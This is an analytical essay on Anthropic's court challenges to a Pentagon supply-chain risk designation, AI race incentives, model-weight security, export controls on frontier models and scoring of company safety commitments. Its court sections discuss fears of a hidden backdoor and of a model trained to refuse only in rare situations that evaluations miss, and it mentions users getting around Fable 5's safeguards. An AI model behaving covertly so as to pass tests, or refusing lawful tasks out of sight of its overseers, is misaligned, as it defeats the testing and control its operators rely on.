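Hegseth used two laws that let officials exclude a supplier if its products could make government computer systems vulnerable. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it worried in 2010 that a globalized technology industry had left the military open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

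| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What officials may do | Exclude the supplier from purchases for the military's national security systems | Bar the agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
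| Supplier's chance to respond | Not required beforehand | Required beforehand, except in urgent cases |
| Court that heard Anthropic's case | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result by early December 2026 | Judge struck down the designation | Judges upheld the designation, 2-1 |

Hegseth's public announcement went further than § 3252 allows, because the law doesn't let him stop contractors from dealing with a supplier on unrelated work. The Justice Department later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. It also said that the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system.

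Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress gave the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit the sole power to review actions under § 4713. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged the designation under that section, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in a district court in California. It filed both cases on 9 March.

### Why the California judge found retaliation

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on the whole case on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond before punishing it. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under § 3252 and acted arbitrarily.

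The government's evidence was thin. Its whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, perhaps through a hidden backdoor.

Anthropic showed that once it has delivered a model to the Pentagon, it can't change the model, shut it down or read what users type. To change how Claude behaves, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. The government largely abandoned its backdoor argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

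The remaining claim was that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic. Michael had written that the risk grew partly because the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin took this as evidence that officials were punishing criticism. She also pointed to Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act and to Michael's friendly email of 4 March. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with advanced cyber abilities. Officials who feared sabotage would probably not have wanted the company's help with cybersecurity.

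Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. Her reasoning is most convincing about Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which would have done little to protect military systems. It is less clear that Anthropic's speech caused the contract to collapse, because the company's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms was reason enough.

### Why the appeals court sided with the Pentagon

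In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave less weight to one company's financial losses than to the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The court decided the case on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

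The judges first had to decide what "manipulate" means in § 4713. Anthropic argued that the law is about hostile conduct, because Congress put the word alongside sabotage and malicious functions. The majority thought a supplier could manipulate a product without a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, even if its reasons are good.

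This reading doesn't conflict with Lin's view of § 3252. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the words "adversary" and "subvert" in that law more clearly require a bad motive, and the majority accepted that she could reasonably find none.

The majority then found the Pentagon's fear reasonable. Anthropic trains its values into Claude, which had refused some government users' requests. The disagreement over the military operation had also left officials unsure whether the model would do what they needed. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing national security work, as the Associated Press (2026) reported. He wrote that the Pentagon had also reasonably worried that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's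 *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Suppose the Pentagon used Claude in a ship's missile defense system, and Anthropic considered this lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't change the version already on the ship, but it could train the next version to refuse. The Pentagon's tests would probably catch a model that refused often, but they might miss one that refused only in a rare situation, so the fear of such a refusal wasn't baseless.

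But the evidence that Anthropic would do this was weak. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government repeatedly cited, came from the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates.

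Many AI suppliers could fail the same test. If OpenAI controls its classifiers on the Pentagon's classified network, as it says it does, it has more influence over a model in use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The difference was that Anthropic openly disagreed with the Pentagon about two uses.

Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon could simply have ended the contract. The majority replied that ending it for the same stated reasons would have hurt the company's reputation just as much, and noted that Anthropic's reported value had since risen above $900 billion. They accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude. They also thought that allowing Anthropic to contest the decision afterwards satisfied the Fifth Amendment.

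The two courts disagreed most directly about free speech. In the majority's timeline, extracted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had argued for AI safeguards for years, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract and wanted to expand the relationship. Hegseth acted only after Amodei rejected the new clause. The majority concluded that Anthropic's refusal to sign, not its advocacy, had caused the exclusion.

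That timeline explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated business. Only Lin was reviewing that wider ban, which may partly explain why she and the D.C. Circuit judges reached different conclusions from many of the same events.

### Judge Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" far too broadly. She argued that the surrounding words limit it to subversive or deceptive acts, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage. She warned that the ruling would force a contractor to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. Because she thought the statute didn't authorize the designation, she didn't decide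 whether it also violated the First Amendment.

Her reading better fits a law about supply-chain security, although Congress chose broader words in 2018 than in the older law. The majority's reading could have odd results. Lawyers analysing the ruling in the National Law Review suggest that officials could designate an online software company simply because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

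On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or with the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They said Hegseth had announced his conclusion before giving his reasons, which they considered a sign that the reasons were a pretext.

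On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing and said the case raised no legal question of broad importance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are little basis for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

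### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

The government's best argument is that the public can hold it accountable but can't vote out a supplier's chief executive. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or refuse to pay for a weapon. The supplier may also lack secret information that the government has about a threat. If each company set its own limits on lawful operations, the country's defence would depend partly on the moral views of a few executives.

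Armed forces also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its bans. That arrangement would be absurd for officers with minutes to stop a missile. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but the government's general concern is still reasonable. After Lin's ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

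The best argument for Anthropic starts from the freedom to decline work. An engineer may refuse to build something she considers unsafe or wrong, even if it is legal, and a company can reasonably do the same. The developer also knows a lot about how its model fails. Amodei told Michael that the two bans came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models, not from a wish to second-guess the military's expertise. A refusal also does not stop the government from buying another model or building its own, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

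A government's right to decide what its armed forces do is mostly compatible with a company's right to decide what it sells. If a supplier agreed to a use and then tried to withdraw the model during an operation, the government would have the better case. But Anthropic stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon had worked under them for months. Ending the contract would have respected both rights, whereas the designation punished the company for refusing to change its terms.

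The argument is harder when only one company can supply something a country urgently needs, because its refusal then comes close to a veto. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto, but he had also told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which makes the accusation much less convincing.

### Can an army avoid depending on one supplier?

Armies could make such disputes less important by designing systems that let them replace any model. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) use the Anthropic case to argue for this approach. They want a state to keep "decision sovereignty", which means control over how its forces use a model's answers, which model does each task, when versions change, what the system refuses and records, and who approves an action. An officer might approve every strike but still lack real control if a supplier's rules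 determined which options she saw.

Wei and Shu describe five ways a supplier can influence military decisions, none of which requires bad intentions:

- It can build restrictions into the model or its terms of service.
- An update can change what the model recommends or refuses.
- The supplier can withdraw the model, or gain bargaining power from the possibility that it might.
- The army may be unable to find out why the model refused a request.
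- Staff may gradually adapt their own expectations to what the model does.

They propose putting commercial models inside a larger system that the state owns. The state's software would send each task to a suitable model, apply the military's rules to the answer, keep a record and require an authorized person to approve any serious action. The military could then ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. Trump's six-month transition period suggests that the Pentagon was not ready to replace Claude immediately.

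The basic advice is sensible, but Wei and Shu don't test it in an experiment, and they withhold the details of their design as trade secrets. Replacing a model may also be harder than they imply, because the army would have to test the whole system again.

Wei and Shu's approach would also weaken safety commitments. If the state controls what the system refuses, the developer loses one of its few ways to stop an abuse. An army that can easily switch models can also avoid any limit that only one company insists on. They would still require human approval before an attack, which would preserve part of what Anthropic wanted, but the state could later drop that rule without asking a supplier.

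### How much force did Anthropic's limits have?

The dispute shows that a company can keep a voluntary promise even when doing so is expensive. Anthropic says the Pentagon's action has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA. Anthropic's soaring value suggests that it could afford the loss, but a start-up that depended on one defence contract might have given in.

The limits had much less effect on the Pentagon. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, and it could not check whether officials obeyed the two that remained. Its final refusal restricted the use of Claude, but the Pentagon could look for the same capabilities elsewhere, and other developers accepted terms based on lawful use.

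The September ruling makes future refusals riskier. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to treat the ban as an active requirement despite Anthropic's victory in California. A developer that insists on a limit may therefore lose both its own Pentagon contract and its sales to other companies for Pentagon work. The 17 former officials warned that companies can't keep their safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. Developers may respond by making fewer or vaguer promises about military use.

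The two laws are American, so the case is weak evidence of how other governments would respond if, for example, Mistral refused a request from the French defence ministry or a Chinese developer refused one from China's army. It also doesn't show why Anthropic's competitors in the United States accepted the Pentagon's terms. They may have feared the same treatment, agreed with the Pentagon or negotiated limits that the public hasn't seen. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so opinion inside those companies was not uniform.

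## Do the commitments address rivalry between states?

Company commitments do very little about rivalry between states. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each said some of their safety measures may depend on what competitors do, but none of them promises to hold back a capability because another country might race to match it. Twice in 2026, the US government helped decide who would receive or learn about a new AI capability. In June, foreign users of Anthropic's best models lost access with almost no warning. In December, most of the world learned from public statements that AI had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

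### A race between two developers

A developer that releases a powerful model early keeps most of the benefit, while everyone is exposed to the added danger. The same is true of a state that rushes a model into military use.

Suppose a US developer and a Chinese developer each need three more months to finish the safeguards on a new model. A developer that releases its model early gains 3 points, because it wins customers and gives its own country a military advantage. Each early release also takes 2 points from both developers, because it makes a disaster more likely. These numbers are invented. The first number in each cell is the US developer's result, and the second is the Chinese developer's.

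| | Chinese developer waits | Chinese developer releases early |
|---|---|---|
| US developer waits | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| US developer releases early | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the Chinese developer waits, the US developer gains 1 point by releasing early and 0 by waiting. If the Chinese developer releases early, the US developer loses 1 point by releasing early too and 2 by waiting. The US developer therefore does better by releasing early in both cases, and the Chinese developer faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both release early and lose 1 point, although neither would lose anything if both waited.

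A company can't fix this by waiting alone, because that only moves the result from the bottom right of the table to the top right, where it is worse off and its rival is better off. An agreement could get both to wait, but each would want a way to check that the other was keeping it. The table also leaves out every other country, although a disaster could harm them too.

The result depends on the size of the danger and the value of being first. If each early release lowered each side's score by 4 points instead of 2, a developer would do better to wait whatever its rival did. People who disagree about slowing AI down often disagree about these two quantities.

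### What company documents say about competitors

Anthropic describes this problem in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to meet some of these recommendations anyway, but says it can't commit to following all of them on its own.

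In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic says what it will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
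| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, now or soon, have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the appendix, Anthropic makes no promise for what may be the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. "All competitors" presumably includes Chinese companies, so one developer anywhere that reveals little about its safety work could prevent the second promise from ever applying. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It also says it may pause in other circumstances, but doesn't commit to it.

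Anthropic has a useful rule for decisions that the race influences. If it thinks the danger from the industry's models is high but goes ahead partly because its own model adds little to that danger, it must publish an analysis comparing its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors'. Readers could then at least see that competition had affected the decision. If the argument that its model adds little plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

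OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) says the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit how far OpenAI could lower its requirements, but the clause still lets a competitor's carelessness weaken OpenAI's safeguards.

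Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. It said its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

All these clauses are about rival companies, and none covers a defence ministry that rushes a model into service because it fears another ministry's progress. Anthropic comes closest in its recommendations for industry. It wants countries to harmonize their rules to avoid a race to the bottom, and suggests that developers bound by a credible common regime needn't treat one another as threats to their model weights. This resembles arms control, in which states accept limits because their rivals accept them too, but Anthropic can't create such a regime by itself.

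OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that all developers promise not to cross certain levels of capability until people can understand and monitor AI better. One measure of capability would be perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score usually means a more capable model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think limiting perplexity would be good but less effective than other ways to slow AI, partly because developers could game the measure. Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss progress made after pretraining, the long first stage of training. A shared limit would still address the problem in the table better than any of the clauses above, if Chinese developers accepted it too.

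### Do democracies have to lead?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also warned that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, so he wants democracies to slow down without losing their lead. According to Reuters' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, he urged the United States to tighten controls on chip exports to China and stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models, that is, training their own models on the American models' answers. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, describes his plan as starting with outside evaluators inside companies, then moving to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually to coordination across the whole world.

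A rival may see only the part of this plan about staying ahead. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back China's AI. President Trump also rejected the call to slow down, because "whoever wins AI wins". Like Amodei, he started from the idea that the United States must stay ahead, but he drew the opposite conclusion.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example encourages others to copy its speed as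 well as its safety practices.

Amodei responds that other countries and companies would build advanced AI without Anthropic, so by staying near the front it can at least influence how they do it. He says companies become more interested in a safety practice when people who turn down their job offers say they chose Anthropic because of it. That may well work among companies in California that recruit the same people, but it is much weaker evidence that the Chinese government would become more cautious because an American company had.

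The answer also depends on how much the United States would lose by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months and that leading US developers have about 16 times as much computing power. The computing advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but distillation may cut that lead roughly in half. If American companies released their models later, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to distill them, so the gap might not shrink much. These estimates rest on little direct evidence. If they are roughly right, the United States would lose less by waiting alone than the table suggests.

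A lead of several months would allow a delay of several months, but not one of several years. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and therefore probably an agreement with China. The group would pause AI research first, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and resume it if negotiations failed and China was determined to race. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

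Amodei gives a good reason for a careful company to stay in the field, and for democracies not to fall far behind. But he doesn't show that a larger lead is always safer. If China responded to a larger American lead by cutting its own testing, both countries could be in more danger.

### Can a company stop a state from stealing its weights?

A technological lead is of little use if a rival can steal the technology. A state that copied a model's weights could run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's safety systems. Fear of theft can also make a race worse, because a government that expects its rival to obtain a model may want to use the model first.

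*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), from the American research organization RAND, sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a company should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
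| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5. The most capable states can spend years and up to about $1 billion on a single target. They can find software flaws that nobody else knows about, tamper with equipment before it is delivered, or recruit an employee. Developers must also keep their model weights on machines that serve millions of customers, which gives attackers far more ways in than isolated storage would. RAND thought reaching SL5 would take new research and help from national security agencies.

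Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from 2025, required AI Safety Level 3 security for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. This standard was meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers using broad, untargeted methods, but it didn't cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. In May 2025 the company also excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control from the standard. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control.

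Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons knowledge came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a flaw in the model's refusals was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few of its employees could steal a model. This reasoning is fairly sound for terrorism but weak for rivalry between states, because a foreign government needs only one copy of the model and one employee willing to take it.

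Version 3.4 recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could substitute for scarce weapons experts or automate large research teams. Anthropic's own promise is to fund ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing outside software with its own. These steps should make theft harder, but they don't show which of RAND's levels Anthropic has reached.

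### Anthropic's six-week training delay

Security was also one of the main reasons Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, a delay Amodei announced on 30 November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had raised its standards and needed time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month.

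Amodei considered a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues. If researchers find better methods during the six weeks, they can use them in the January run and make up much of the lost time. UA.News reports that Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to offset some but not all of the delay. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and it is moving more than 100 other employees, which could slow its research further.

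Both assessments can be right. Anthropic's next model may arrive several weeks late while the date at which AI becomes dangerous hardly changes, because that date depends on years of research.

Anthropic has also begun an experiment that could matter more, in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland's group predicts that the wait, if applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent.

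The estimate of two to three days also doesn't measure what Anthropic gained. If better security prevents a theft next year, the six-week delay will have been well worth it. But if the estimate is right, Anthropic gave up very little of its lead, so the delay gives a Chinese developer or the Chinese government hardly any reason to slow down in return.

An earlier decision may have set Anthropic back further. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

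### How Washington restricted new models in June 2026

Governments can also decide who gets a model after its developer has chosen to release it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the US government review certain powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The review was voluntary, and by its terms the order created no licensing requirement.

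Ten days later, the government used a compulsory power to restrict access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its restricted Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models after claims that users could get around those safeguards, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't separate US citizens from everyone else, so it shut off the affected models worldwide. This was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

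On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the loss of access.

OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 that month at the US government's request. It first offered the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive testing but said, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers". The company called the arrangement temporary and worried that such a process would restrict access for international partners, among others.

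The US government had a legitimate concern, since a model that helps users find security flaws could do damage within hours of its release. But an order against all foreign nationals restricts a hospital in Toronto as much as a hostile intelligence service. Anthropic also had only an hour and a half to comply, which left little chance to warn foreign governments that relied on its models.

Company safety frameworks do not protect foreign users from losing access to AI models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in its framework to keep serving an ally if Washington objects. A government that has lost access in an afternoon has a good reason to build its own models or buy Chinese ones. Either choice could add to the rivalry that the restrictions were partly meant to manage.

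### Who learned about the cryptography weaknesses?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that in "recent months", while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They didn't name the algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates.

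The public had learned about the discoveries three days earlier, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that they affected systems in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the US standards for these methods and pose no immediate threat to the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the US government and the companies coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings.

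The British government knew more about the discovery than the public did. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had heard about it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. It isn't clear when Britain was told, and the companies' statement mentions no foreign government.

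Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security". This should reassure bank customers, but not a foreign ministry that doesn't know whether another state can read its messages. The NSA protects American networks and also intercepts foreign communications, so it has a use for the weaknesses it is helping to fix. There is no public evidence that it has exploited them.

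The companies had good reasons not to name the algorithms, since doing so would have shown every hostile intelligence service where to look. The public warning also gave all countries the most important advice, to switch to post-quantum cryptography.

But countries need to know how quickly to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. The NCSC has kept its target of 1 January 2031 for the highest-priority work, and CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that the full British migration runs until 2035. Whitehouse considers that timetable sufficient. A government that hasn't seen the findings can't tell whether to follow the companies' timetable or Britain's.

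The US government and the companies could tell more governments which systems to replace first without revealing how the attacks work. OpenAI already gives Germany and Japan access to its restricted cyber models. Briefing more governments would still increase the chance of a leak, and it would exclude rivals such as China. The Seoul pledge doesn't ask companies to warn foreign governments, so it wouldn't settle whether they should.

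AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the US National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their work on cryptography. Both companies appear to be continuing. They argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which is the same reasoning as in the payoff table. The argument is more convincing for finding flaws than for releasing models, because defenders can use a discovery to replace weak systems before an attacker finds the same flaw.

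### How far do Chinese commitments match Western ones?

Chinese developers have made similar safety promises under closer state supervision. The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compared them with the Seoul commitments and found some identical wording.

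| Subject | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for severe threats | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about what models can do | Yes | Yes |
| Security of data and critical infrastructure | More comprehensive | Less comprehensive |
| Safety measures for open-source projects | Specific promise | No equivalent promise |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk, and what to do if a model crosses one | Not central | Central |

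The promise on open-source projects matters because many leading Chinese models are open. But the difference on thresholds probably matters more for international security. A company that only promises to test its model can find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking that promise. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to boost the economy.

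Few Chinese companies have made the stronger promise. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai are the only Chinese companies among the Seoul signatories. In December 2025, METR listed 12 companies that had published a safety framework, and none of them was Chinese.

The Chinese companies' commitments are voluntary, but they may have some official force. The industry alliance that led the work on them takes guidance from the industry ministry, and Singer notes that the alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for Chinese rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. State backing could make the companies more likely to keep their commitments at home. It helps less when the danger comes from the Chinese state, and US government involvement is likewise less help to countries that worry about American AI.

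Companies can also keep all these promises while competing fiercely. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that MiniMax was behind about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Chinese developers had used to distill Claude, according to ChinaTalk. MiniMax had signed the Seoul commitments a year earlier, but those cover how a company manages the risks of its own models, not whether it copies a rival's.

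## Do companies keep these commitments, and can outsiders tell?

AI companies have kept some of their promises and rewritten others, and they publish too little for outsiders to tell whether they have kept the rest. Two studies and a safety index, all based mainly on public documents, gave most companies low marks in 2025 and 2026. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers work with confidential material. These researchers mostly study how models behave in training and inside the company, and none of the announced arrangements clearly covers military customers.

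### Scores on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 15 companies that signed the pledge in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the pledge's wording. A company earned a point only if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights.

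The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent.

Companies scored worst on their promise to protect model weights, which is the promise most relevant to theft by foreign states. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and two defence suppliers, Palantir and Scale AI.

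A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had chosen to disclose by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent protection against spies might score zero because it kept quiet to avoid helping them, while another might earn the point by publishing a security policy that its staff don't follow. Some signatories mostly don't develop their own models, so they may have few model weights to protect.

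The pledge was hard to score partly because it was vague. Its scope also changed between signings. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than the best in the industry, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, adapted to what each company does, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done to meet each one. Unlike the scores, such a report could show whether a pledge had changed a company's behaviour.

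The pledge doesn't mention military customers, so none of the 30 indicators covers them, and a company could score 100 percent while selling militaries software for choosing targets.

### Twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored the content of 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons and suggests improvements for each of the 780 scores.

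Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The table shows the median for each part of risk management, and the score a company would get by adopting the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks.

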